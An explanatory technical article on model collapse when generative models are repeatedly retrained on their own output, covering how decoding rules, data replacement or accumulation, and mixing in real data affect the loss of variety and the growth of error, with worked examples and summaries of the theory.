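# Error amplification when a model is repeatedly retrained on its own output: beam search, sampling and compounding noise

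## The retraining loop and the ways a model turns probabilities into text

Self-training means training a model on outputs or labels that it or its predecessor produced. For example, a translation system can translate English text into German, then train on its own German as if a person had written it. The practice becomes a loop when the resulting model produces data for its successor. A round, which many papers call a "generation", is one pass through the loop (generate data, train on it, obtain the next model). Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote. A pseudo-label is a model's own answer to an unlabelled input, used as if it were the correct answer.

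A mistake in one round of retraining can become training data for the next. Researchers call the resulting degradation model collapse. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), in which a small language model got worse when retrained on its predecessors' text. Yet people also run such loops on purpose, because a round of self-training often improves a model. Errors can grow, level off or shrink, depending on the loop's setup.

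*Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2019) traces self-training to Scudder (1965) and cites Yarowsky (1995), who used it to work out which sense of an ambiguous word is meant in a sentence. The method was developed on classification problems, where the common view was that it helps only if a good fraction of the model's guesses are right, since training would otherwise reinforce the mistakes.

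### The loop and its three choices

For any generative model, the loop runs as follows:

1. Train a first model on real data.
2. Give the current model prompts or unlabelled inputs, and turn its probabilities into outputs with some decoding rule.
3. Keep all of the outputs, or select some of them.
4. Build the next training set from these outputs and whatever earlier data remains.
5. Train the next model on that set.
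6. Return to step 2.

In the classic version, as He and colleagues describe it, the real labelled examples stay in the training set at every round, and step 3 usually keeps the model's most confident answers. Many later experiments drop both features. A verifier, meaning anything that accepts or rejects an output before reuse (a test, a proof checker, a vote, a person), would also act at step 3.

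Much of the disagreement between experiments comes from differences in three choices: the decoding rule in step 2, the treatment of earlier data in step 4, and the starting weights for training in step 5. The decoding rule needs the most explanation, so it is covered separately below.

*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) defines the two standard ways of handling data from earlier rounds. Under "Replace", each round trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under "Accumulate", each round trains on the original real data and all the synthetic data generated so far. Accumulate keeps all the real data, but its share of the training set shrinks. If all batches are the same size, real data makes up half of the set after one round and a tenth after nine. The training set also grows each round, so unless an experiment controls for size, comparing Accumulate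 with Replace mixes the effect of keeping older data with the effect of having more data.

It is also possible to mix real data into every round. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) distinguishes "fully synthetic" training from "partially synthetic" training, which combines the last model's output with original data. Turgeman and Tirer study a variant closer to scraping the web, in which each new batch contains some fresh real examples and the training procedure cannot tell them from the generated ones. Shumailov and colleagues put most of these arrangements into one formula. Write $R$ for the distribution of the original data, $D_t$ for the distribution of the data at round $t$, and $M_t$ for the model fitted to that data. The data for the following round is then a mixture of the three:

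$$D_{t+1} = a_t M_t + b_t D_t + c_t R,$$

where the three weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Replacing means $a_t = 1$. Mixing in original data means $c_t > 0$. Accumulating corresponds roughly to a $b_t$ that climbs towards 1 as the pile grows.

The weights each round starts from deserve more attention. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) began every round with a newly initialised network, so the model could learn about language only from that round's training set. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) instead fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same pretrained base model each time, so only text passed between rounds, but each round began with the base model's original knowledge. Other loops continue training the previous round's model, so changes to the weights carry over along with the text.

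### From scores to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

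Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. If the text continues with "all", the loss in this example is 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is 2.53. The average loss over a body of text is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text, whether the text is human or synthetic. The decoding rule therefore matters a great deal in a retraining loop, because the next model learns to match the frequencies in the text the rule produced, which may differ from the previous model's probabilities.

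### Six decoding rules on one small tree

Suppose a model has to report yesterday's weather in two words. The first word is "It" with probability 0.6 or "Rain" with probability 0.4. After "It", the model gives 0.4 to "rained", 0.35 to "poured" and 0.25 to "drizzled". After "Rain", it gives 0.9 to "fell" and 0.1 to "came". A sentence's probability is the product of its two word probabilities, so "Rain fell" is the most probable of the five possible sentences, at 0.36.

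Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It chooses "It" (0.6) over "Rain" (0.4) and continues with "rained", producing a sentence with a probability of only 0.24. It misses the more probable sentence, "Rain fell", because that sentence begins with the less probable word.

Beam search keeps the k most probable partial outputs at each step. With k = 2, it keeps both first words, scores all five extensions, retains "Rain fell" (0.36) and "It rained" (0.24), and returns "Rain fell". Real vocabularies allow too many sentences to score them all, so beam search is still approximate and can discard a promising partial output early.

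Pure sampling draws each token at random using the model's unmodified probabilities. In 1,000 draws from the tree, "Rain fell" should appear about 360 times and "Rain came" about 40 times.

Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw by dividing every score by a number τ. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely.

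Truncation sampling removes improbable tokens, rescales the probabilities of the rest and samples from them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, where k is fixed. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) introduced top-p because a fixed k suits some contexts badly, since the number of reasonable next words can range from one to hundreds.

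The table gives the expected number of times each sentence appears in 1,000 outputs.

| Sentence | Greedy | Beam search, k = 2 | Pure sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained | 1,000 | 0 | 240 | 321 | 320 | 240 |
| It poured | 0 | 0 | 210 | 246 | 280 | 210 |
| It drizzled | 0 | 0 | 150 | 125 | 0 | 150 |
| Rain fell | 0 | 1,000 | 360 | 304 | 360 | 400 |
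| Rain came | 0 | 0 | 40 | 4 | 40 | 0 |

Temperature applies to each token separately, so lowering it pushes the model towards the greedy sentence, "It rained", and away from the most probable sentence. Top-k truncation removes "It drizzled", which has a 15% chance, because two other verbs rank above it, but keeps the much rarer "Rain came". Top-p truncation keeps "It drizzled" and removes "Rain came".

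The tree stands for a single prompt. A real loop uses thousands of prompts, and beam search returns a different sentence for most of them, so the resulting dataset still varies across prompts but lacks alternative sentences for the same prompt.

People choose decoding rules by task. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, compared rules across five kinds of generation. They found that deterministic rules such as beam search did better where the input tightly constrains the output, as in translation, while random rules did better for stories. On open-ended text with the 2019 model GPT-2, Holtzman and colleagues saw beam search get stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling from the same prompt produced nonsense, which they attributed to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often.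 They also found that a phrase became more probable each time it appeared, a small feedback loop inside a single output. The 2026 draft by Jurafsky and Martin still describes greedy text as generic and repetitive and pure sampling as too random, with temperature, top-k and top-p as the standard compromises.

### Four ways for error to enter

Chance is the simplest source of error. Twenty pure samples from the tree will contain no "Rain came" about 44% of the time, and a model trained only on those twenty sentences has no examples of the phrase. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error, and it shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

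A model can also fail to fit its training data, however much of it there is. Shumailov and colleagues separate failures caused by the model's form, such as using one bell curve for data with two humps, from those caused by the training procedure. They point out that the limits of the model's form, acting alone, do harm only in the first round. Later models have the same form as the first, so they can copy its output exactly.

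Their list has no entry for the decoding rule, because their mathematics assumes that each dataset is a random sample from the model. Their language-model experiment, however, generated its data by beam search. As He and colleagues explain, sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity that self-training optimises, and beam search gives a biased one. If training continues from the last model's weights on pure samples from that model, the average gradient is zero, so the model should not change except through chance and the noise that training procedures add deliberately. Training on beam-search output, by contrast, keeps changing the model unless it already puts all its probability on the sentences that the search returns. More data does not help, because beam search returns the same sentence each time it is given the same prompt. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie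 and Hu, 2026) makes the same point about low temperature and tight truncation, which remove rare outputs from the next training set.

A loop can preserve its distribution perfectly and still repeat false content. If it snowed yesterday, all five sentences are false, and a loop with unlimited samples, a perfectly flexible model and pure sampling will reproduce the falsehood in every round. But if "Rain came" were the only mistake in the tree, top-p sampling would remove it, so a rule that distorts the distribution can make the data more accurate. Training can also sometimes average out scattered mistakes.

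### Variety and correctness

Retraining can make a model's output less varied without making it less correct. For example, a model that always answers "Rain fell" is repetitive but right if it did rain. Output can also become incoherent while staying varied. Liu and Han ran loops on eight small models, of one to four billion parameters, and three became incoherent within three rounds. Their text kept scoring high on variety because incoherent text seldom repeats itself.

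The term "model collapse" covers both kinds of damage and several more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions in use. Some concern error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Others concern the shape of the output, such as shrinking variance, vanished rare cases, merged categories or invented content. One concerns how much a model gains from additional data. Claims about collapse are hard to compare without knowing which definition is used, because the same result can count as collapse under one and not under another. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed flat. The original experimenters called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same curve as evidence against collapse because the error had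 stopped rising.

The common measures each catch only part of the damage:

- Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so a lower value on held-out human text means better prediction.
- BLEU scores an output by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 1 that translation papers usually multiply by 100.
- The share of unique n-grams divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts by the total number of such sequences, and it falls as texts repeat themselves or one another.
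- Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of each output with the other outputs as references, so a high value means that the outputs resemble one another.
- MAUVE compares a collection of model text with a collection of human text, using another model's numerical representations of both, and gives a value between 0 and 1 that rises as the two collections become more alike.
- Collision probability is the chance that two independent draws are identical: about 0.26 for pure sampling from the weather tree, and 1 for greedy decoding or beam search.

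Researchers also use perplexity to measure how predictable a model's output is to a fixed model. In this use, a low value doesn't mean the text is good, because repetitive text is very easy to predict. Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should aim for the perplexity of human text rather than the lowest possible perplexity.

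## Theory: how finite samples lose rare outcomes

A model repeatedly retrained only on the previous round's output loses variety even with pure sampling, which does not push it in any particular direction. Each finite sample misses some outcomes by chance, and those gaps carry over to the next model.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, by Seddik and colleagues, analyzes this loss in a very simple language model, a table of frequencies. Training means counting how often each continuation follows a given context. If 350 of 1,000 training sentences are "Rain fell", the next model produces that sentence with probability 0.35.

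### Why variety shrinks

Suppose each round draws n outputs from the current table, discards all earlier data and counts again. Drawing two outputs from the new table is the same as picking two entries from the list of n, where both picks may land on the same entry. That happens with probability 1/n, and then the outputs match for certain. Otherwise the picks are two independent draws from the old table, and they match with the old table's collision probability. Write $C_m$ for the average collision probability after m rounds. Then

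$$C_m = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) C_{m-1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 - C_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m (1 - C_0).$$

The chance that two outputs differ is $1 - C_m$, and each round multiplies it, on average, by $1 - 1/n$. The same arithmetic describes genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants by chance.

In the weather tree, two pure samples differ with probability 0.74. With 20 draws per round, that probability halves about every 13.5 rounds. With 1,000 draws, it halves about every 693 rounds and falls by only 1% in the first ten.

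Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. An outcome with probability 1/1,000 is missing from a sample of 1,000 with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. Its frequency in the new table is then zero, so it can never return. Now take 1,000 outcomes that are all equally likely. A single round loses about 368 of them on average, yet the chance that two outputs differ only falls from 0.999 to 0.998. A slow change in collision probability is therefore weak evidence that rare content has survived. (A neural network is more forgiving here, because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.)

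Every loop of this kind ends with one outcome. Seddik and colleagues proved that each outcome's chance of being the survivor equals its starting probability, so "Rain fell" would take over in 36% of loops and "Rain came" in 4%. Pure sampling is unbiased in the sense that the probabilities stay the same when averaged over many loops. Seddik and colleagues also showed that the average time to reach a single outcome is between order n and order n². For the weather tree with n = 1,000 draws, that average is at least 931 rounds and at most about 744,000. In their simulations, the times grew roughly in proportion to n, which suggests that the upper bound greatly overstates how long variety lasts.

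Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, showed that the same thing happens in exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. Their argument uses martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. A martingale that stays within a bounded range must eventually settle, and in this loop it can settle only where sampling no longer produces any variation.

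### How fast symbols are forgotten

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how long a particular symbol lasts. If it occurs λ times in the original data, the chance that it survives k rounds is at least

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

The number $g_k$ always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The bound closely matched their simulations, and for rare symbols it gives these chances of survival:

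| Copies in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

All but the rarest symbols have about an even chance of surviving a little under three rounds for each copy in the original data. Suresh and colleagues also repeatedly retrained n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, on their own output, using the Wikipedia corpus WikiText-2 and generating a million tokens per round. The theory covers only single symbols, but its bounds also held for the longer word sequences.

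The conclusion that forgetting "takes a long time" is fair for common words but much less reassuring for names, unusual facts and long phrases, since most long word sequences in any corpus occur only once.

### The Gaussian case

For continuous data, the standard example is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Each round draws n numbers from the current Gaussian, estimates a mean and a variance from them, and passes on only the new Gaussian. With the usual unbiased estimate, each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1. The variance still tends to zero because these factors compound. For example, a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance.

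Suresh and colleagues bounded the speed of the decline. If σ₀ is the starting standard deviation and ε is any smaller value, the probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k rounds is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\epsilon}\, e^{-k/(4n-1)}.$$

For n = 1,000, this bound guarantees a 95% chance that the standard deviation is below a tenth of its starting value by about round 21,000. The bound is loose, because the chance is already about 50% near round 4,600. In a typical run, the variance halves about every 690 rounds, almost the same half-life as in the frequency table.

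Meanwhile, the mean drifts until the variance reaches zero, then stays where it is. Yet the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit, a result from Shumailov and colleagues that Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) restate in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. Both results hold because a few runs in which the variance grows very large dominate the average, while in almost every run the variance shrinks and the mean settles.

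Keeping the old data changes the outcome completely. Qiao and colleagues cite a theorem by Kazdan and colleagues that, when each round adds n points to everything before it, the average variance levels off at a fraction

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

of the original. That is 84% for n = 10 and 99.8% for n = 1,000. The formula equals the product of the factors $1 - 1/(nt^2)$ over all rounds t. Under replacement every round costs a share of about 1/n, but under accumulation the cost of round t is smaller by a factor of t², and those costs add up to a finite total.

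### Regression: errors that add up

The frequency table and the Gaussian show how variety disappears, while linear regression shows how a model becomes less accurate, because its error is the distance between the fitted line and the true one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a set-up from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, in which a model learns to predict a number from d features using T examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². The next dataset has the same inputs, but its labels are the model's predictions plus fresh noise of the same variance. The next model is then fitted to those labels.

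If each round replaces the labels, the expected error after m rounds is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1} \times m.$$

Each fit absorbs a little of that round's noise and passes it on, and nothing in the later data can reveal the mistake. If the loop accumulates data instead, the multiplier m becomes

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{m^2},$$

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. By round i, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise therefore moves the fit by 1/i as much, and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

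To control for training set size, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third arrangement in which each round discards the old data but generates a dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replace, fixed size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
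| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Larger synthetic datasets greatly slow the growth of the error, but it still grows without limit. A simulation by Seddik and colleagues shows that keeping old data helps even when the training set doesn't grow. Each round used just ten training samples, drawn at random from the pooled data of all earlier rounds, including the real data. After 500 rounds, only one of 100 loops had shrunk to a single token.

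Error grows under replacement because the labels contain fresh noise. If the model is trained on its bare predictions instead, noise can average out.

### How much real data is enough

Training can also include real data at every round. Published results on how much is needed range from one example to far more than the synthetic data, partly because the theorems use different criteria for success.

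Jangjoo and colleagues show that in several of their models, one outside data point per round prevents collapse, however many synthetic samples accompany it. But preventing collapse means only that the model never gets permanently stuck. In the long run, the precision of the fit depends on the number of real points per round, not the number of synthetic ones. For the mean of a Gaussian, their formula gives the same precision as a single fit to twice as many real points as each round supplies. A loop with 50 real points and a million synthetic ones per round would therefore estimate the mean about as well as a single fit to 100 real points.

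They also found that regularisation, a penalty that holds a model's parameters near preset values, can sometimes replace outside data. This worked in their Ising model, a physics model of interacting magnets, but not in a Poisson model, which went to zero under the penalty they tried and recovered a stable spread only with outside data.

Seddik and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the model stay within a chosen distance of the first model trained on real data. Their theorem guarantees this if the number of synthetic samples is exponentially smaller than the number of real ones, but exceeding that limit doesn't mean that the loop collapses. In the same set-up, the average collision probability stays close to its original value even when synthetic samples vastly outnumber a large real dataset.

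In autumn 2026, Turgeman and Tirer proved that repeated Gaussian estimation recovers the true distribution if any fixed, nonzero share of the data is real, and even if that share falls towards zero slowly enough. They add that the estimate of the mean converges more slowly as the share shrinks, so real data still matters over any practical number of rounds. *Preventing Model Collapse*, a geometric analysis of the loop also from autumn 2026, concludes, however, that the effective amount of human data needed is greater than earlier work implied.

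A guarantee about infinitely many rounds is of little use to someone planning five or ten. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) fixes quotas of fresh real data and of the previous model's outputs, then uses measurements from a single round to forecast the probability that coverage of a rare region will drop below a chosen level within a set number of rounds. Rare outcomes go missing early in the frequency table, so this seems to me the more useful kind of threshold.

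### When accumulation is safe, and when it isn't

Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, asked whether accumulation protects models in general, beyond the special cases of regression and Gaussians. They assumed that each round fits its data by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. Their main theorem gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ after any number of rounds T, even as the share of real data vanishes, and it requires the number of samples per round to grow only as a power of log T. The proof uses the same sum as the regression result. Round t moves the parameters by a random amount scaled by 1/t, and the squares of those steps add up to a finite total.

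The theorem requires that the model's log-probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that the data be informative about every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir built models that violate the smoothness condition and collapse even though the real data stays in the training set.

In one of the paper's examples, the true data is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model fits it very well but puts probability of order 1/n on values between 2 and 3, so a set of n synthetic samples has a fair chance of including at least one value in that range. The model family also contains an extremely narrow spike that can sit anywhere in the range. Placing the spike on the stray point raises the likelihood so much that maximum likelihood gives the spike substantial weight, and the second model is badly wrong because of one sample. In another construction, collapse occurs for every sample size n,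 after a number of retraining rounds that can be made to grow arbitrarily slowly with n.

Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial, and argue that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately. The smoothness condition is plausible, but the requirement that the data determine every parameter is harder to accept for large networks, because many different weight settings can produce nearly the same output.

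Accumulation also relies on new samples being added without systematic bias. Qiao and colleagues proved that if each round keeps only the samples closest to a preferred target, the variance goes to zero even though the original data remains.

### "Strong" collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a conclusion that sounds incompatible with all this: even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and mixing in real data doesn't cure it. They studied a single round of regression on a mixture. The real labels follow one linear rule and the synthetic labels follow another. With plenty of data, the fit lands at a weighted average of the two rules. If a share p of the data is synthetic, the fit misses the true rule by p times the gap between them, which leaves a squared error of about

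$$p^2 \times (\text{gap})^2.$$

Adding more data does not remove this error if the mixture stays the same, but the error can be very small. At 1% synthetic data it is one ten-thousandth of the squared gap, and at 50% it is a quarter. If the model has 100 features and the squared gap equals the variance of the label noise, ordinary estimation error exceeds the error from 1% synthetic data until the dataset reaches about a million examples. "Collapse" in this paper means that larger training sets eventually stop helping, which is a much weaker claim than that the model becomes useless.

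The result from Dohmatob and colleagues conflicts with the accumulation results because it assumes that the gap between real and synthetic data stays fixed as the dataset grows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, and Barzilai and Shamir, instead draw synthetic data from a model fitted to the accumulated data, so the model's error shrinks as the dataset grows. The pessimistic result suits a generator with a persistent bias, and the optimistic ones suit a generator whose only error comes from a limited sample.

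In the theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, larger models generally degrade more when the gap is wide, although the trend can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study of single-round training, fits the idea that the gap is what matters. Most of the benefits in the study came from synthetic data that rephrases existing text. Textbook-style passages written from scratch often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text.

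### A drift too slow for the experiments

For 1,000 samples per round, the frequency table predicts that overall variety will fall by 1% in ten rounds. Real training sets are far larger. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on children's stories, starting with about 470 million tokens, replacing the data each round and sampling at temperature 1. The models' loss on held-out stories still rose clearly within ten rounds. By the eighth round, one model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant".

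Part of the discrepancy may come from how the sample size is counted. Seddik and colleagues point out that n in their formula is the number of samples per context. A language has so many contexts that most long ones appear only once even in a huge corpus, and a lookup table with one sample per context loses all its variety in a single round. Neural networks share what they learn across similar contexts, so their effective sample size must be between one and the size of the corpus, but the theory doesn't give a value.

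Jangjoo and colleagues also found that entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, falls at a rate proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. The largest of the story models had 125 million parameters and about four training tokens per parameter. Entropy would fall quickly at that ratio, but the formula assumes far more data than parameters and may not hold there.

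Neither correction explains the non-words. A frequency table can lose outcomes but cannot add new ones, because it only produces outcomes that were in its training data. A network assigns some probability to every possible string of tokens and fits its data imperfectly, so it can produce mistakes that become training examples for the next round.

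## Theory: what repeated beam search, low temperature and truncation do

Unlimited data would stop a frequency table from losing entries by chance, but a decoding rule that favours probable outputs would still skew the results of repeated retraining. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that greedy decoding or beam search would over-represent the most common outputs even if the model matched real text perfectly. We can isolate this effect by assuming that each round generates unlimited text, discards all older data and fits the next model exactly to the new frequencies.

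### Low temperature, repeated

Dividing a model's scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. The next round does this again to probabilities that are already sharper, so the powers multiply. If option i starts with probability $p_i$, then after t rounds it has

$$p_i^{(t)} = \frac{p_i^{\,1/T^t}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,1/T^t}}.$$

At T = 0.9, ten rounds raise the original probabilities to the power 2.87, which turns a 60/40 choice into about 76/24. The table shows the probability of the more likely option at several temperatures.

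| Temperature | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 64.1% | 91.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 66.5% | 76.2% | 96.6% |
| 0.99 | 60.1% | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| 1.1 | 59.1% | 56.3% | 53.9% | 51.5% |

Each round multiplies the logarithm of the odds by 1/T, so the change starts slowly and speeds up. Rare options shrink fastest relative to the most probable one. An option that starts out 100 times less probable is more than 500,000 times less probable after ten rounds at T = 0.9.

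Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, proves that repeated sampling at a temperature below 1 lowers every entropy measure that takes frequencies into account. The number of possible options stays the same because no option's probability reaches exactly zero. With finite samples, however, an option with a probability of one in a million soon goes missing.

People use temperatures in this range. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, found that default settings cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. The configuration file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sets the temperature to 0.6, which would turn a 60/40 choice into 99.5/0.5 in five rounds. The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces default to 1.0, which doesn't cause this distortion.

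In the weather tree, ten rounds of retraining at temperature 0.9 reduce the probability of "Rain fell" from 0.36 to 0.24 and raise that of "It rained", the sentence greedy decoding picks, from 0.24 to 0.39. Further rounds would leave only "It rained", whereas beam search with k = 2 would leave only "Rain fell". Two decoding rules that both favour probable text can therefore make repeated retraining end with different sentences.

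### Low temperature when old data stays

The calculation above replaces the data at every round. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, proved what happens when it accumulates. In their loop, a model starts from a real dataset, generates an output at temperature T, adds it to the dataset and trains again. They assume that the model always reproduces the dataset's frequencies to within a small error. The long-run result depends on the temperature:

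- At T = 1, the probabilities have no preferred direction. If the training errors also average out, the total drift stays finite, and it is smaller for a larger original dataset.
- Above 1, some outputs may vanish, and the rest become almost equally probable.
- Below 1, most outputs vanish. With perfect fitting, a single output takes over from almost every starting point.

The proof tracks the gap between the largest and smallest probabilities in any group of outputs. Any temperature above 1 shrinks this gap, and any temperature below 1 widens it.

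The theorem describes what happens as the dataset grows without limit, but it gives no time scale. Each new output changes the frequencies in a dataset of size k by only about 1/k, so the distribution moves with the logarithm of the dataset's size. At T = 0.9, the dataset must grow to roughly 15,000 times its original size to shift a 60/40 choice to 76/24. Replacing the data each round produces the same shift in ten rounds. Marchi and colleagues warn that the internet will eventually become useless for training unless an older copy is preserved, but their mathematics is compatible with a very slow decline.

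The proof also allows for "some limited amount" of fresh data in each round. It treats that data as a small disturbance, so the conclusion weakens as the share of real data grows. In the two-option example at T = 0.9, the loop settles at about 81/19 if a tenth of every batch is real data with the original 60/40 split, and at about 67/33 if a fifth is real. Fresh data therefore prevents total collapse but doesn't remove the bias, and the remaining bias depends on the share of real data, not on the number of rounds.

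### Truncation, repeated

Top-p sampling at 0.95 rescales the probabilities of the options it keeps, so the next round can remove options that the previous round kept. This stops only when removing the least probable option would leave a total below 0.95. Every remaining option then has a probability above 5%, so at most 19 can remain.

Starting from 100 equally probable options, with ties broken arbitrarily, the loop goes like this:

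| Round | Options left | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 95 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 91 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 79 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 42 | 2.4% |
| 30 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 41 | 19 | 5.3% |

Uneven distributions settle much sooner. If the options have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first round keeps five, the second keeps four, and nothing changes after that.

Truncation preserves the ratios between surviving options, so a 60/40 choice stays at 60/40 as long as both options survive. Top-p sampling keeps cutting options in later rounds, while top-k and min-p do all their cutting in the first. After one round of top-k, only k options remain, and the next round keeps them all. Min-p, a newer rule, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio of each token's probability to the largest, so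 the tokens that pass the first round also pass later ones.

Many systems combine truncation with a temperature below 1. The loop then no longer stops with several options left, because the temperature keeps pushing the least probable remaining option below the threshold until only one remains. If the temperature is above 1 and applied before truncation, the loop instead approaches a set of at most 19 equally probable options.

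Srivastava proves that top-k and top-p sampling raise the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples match, whenever they remove any options. Srivastava also proves that once only k options remain, no temperature can bring this probability below 1/k. For example, keeping 20 of 100 equally likely tokens raises it from 1% to at least 5%.

However, the options that truncation removes may be worth removing. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy on the multiple-choice test, mostly because their answers degenerated or never finished. In the models given the full comparison, the best truncation rule brought accuracy at 1.3 back to within six points of its level at 0.7. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, truncation did not improve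 the accuracy of models that were already stable. So truncation can keep bad text out of the next training set when the tail consists of noise, but it only reduces variety when the sampled text is already clean.

### What a missing tail costs

The harm from lost options depends less on how many are lost than on how often real users need them. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) works this out for data that follows a power law, in which the item of rank i has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law, and one can also think of the items as skills, some needed often and others rarely. The paper's learner is a lookup table that answers correctly if the item appeared in its training data.

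Suppose the generator never produces items beyond rank k. After training on N of its outputs, the learner's error on real data is, up to constant factors,

$$N^{-(\beta-1)/\beta} + k^{-(\beta-1)}.$$

Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows. With β = 1.5 and a cut at rank 1,000, more synthetic data stops helping at around 32,000 samples. The items beyond the cut make up about 2.4% of real data, and the learner gets all of them wrong. Moving the cut to rank 10,000 still leaves an error of about 0.8%, because a power law puts so much of its probability on low-ranked items.

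A low temperature thins the tail without cutting it off. It changes the exponent from β to β/T, which makes rare items rarer and slows learning. (The paper's text attributes this effect to temperatures above 1, but its formula gives it for temperatures below 1.) With β = 1.5, a learner on real data needs 8 times as much data to halve its error. Applying the formula once per round raises that factor to almost 390 after ten rounds at T = 0.9.

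Dohmatob and colleagues also conclude that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In their derivation, they draw a new finite sample at every round, and each sample loses more of the tail. The error from a fixed cut at rank k would not accumulate this way, because a second cut would remove nothing more.

Real data eventually repairs the damage in this model. If a share π of the training set is real, the error stays on its plateau until the dataset reaches a size of order $k^\beta/\pi$, then falls again. With 2% real data and a cut at rank 1,000, that size is about 1.6 million samples. Collecting only rare items is less reliable. The collection has to start almost exactly at the cut, or it misses the items between the cut and its starting point, which are the most common of the missing ones.

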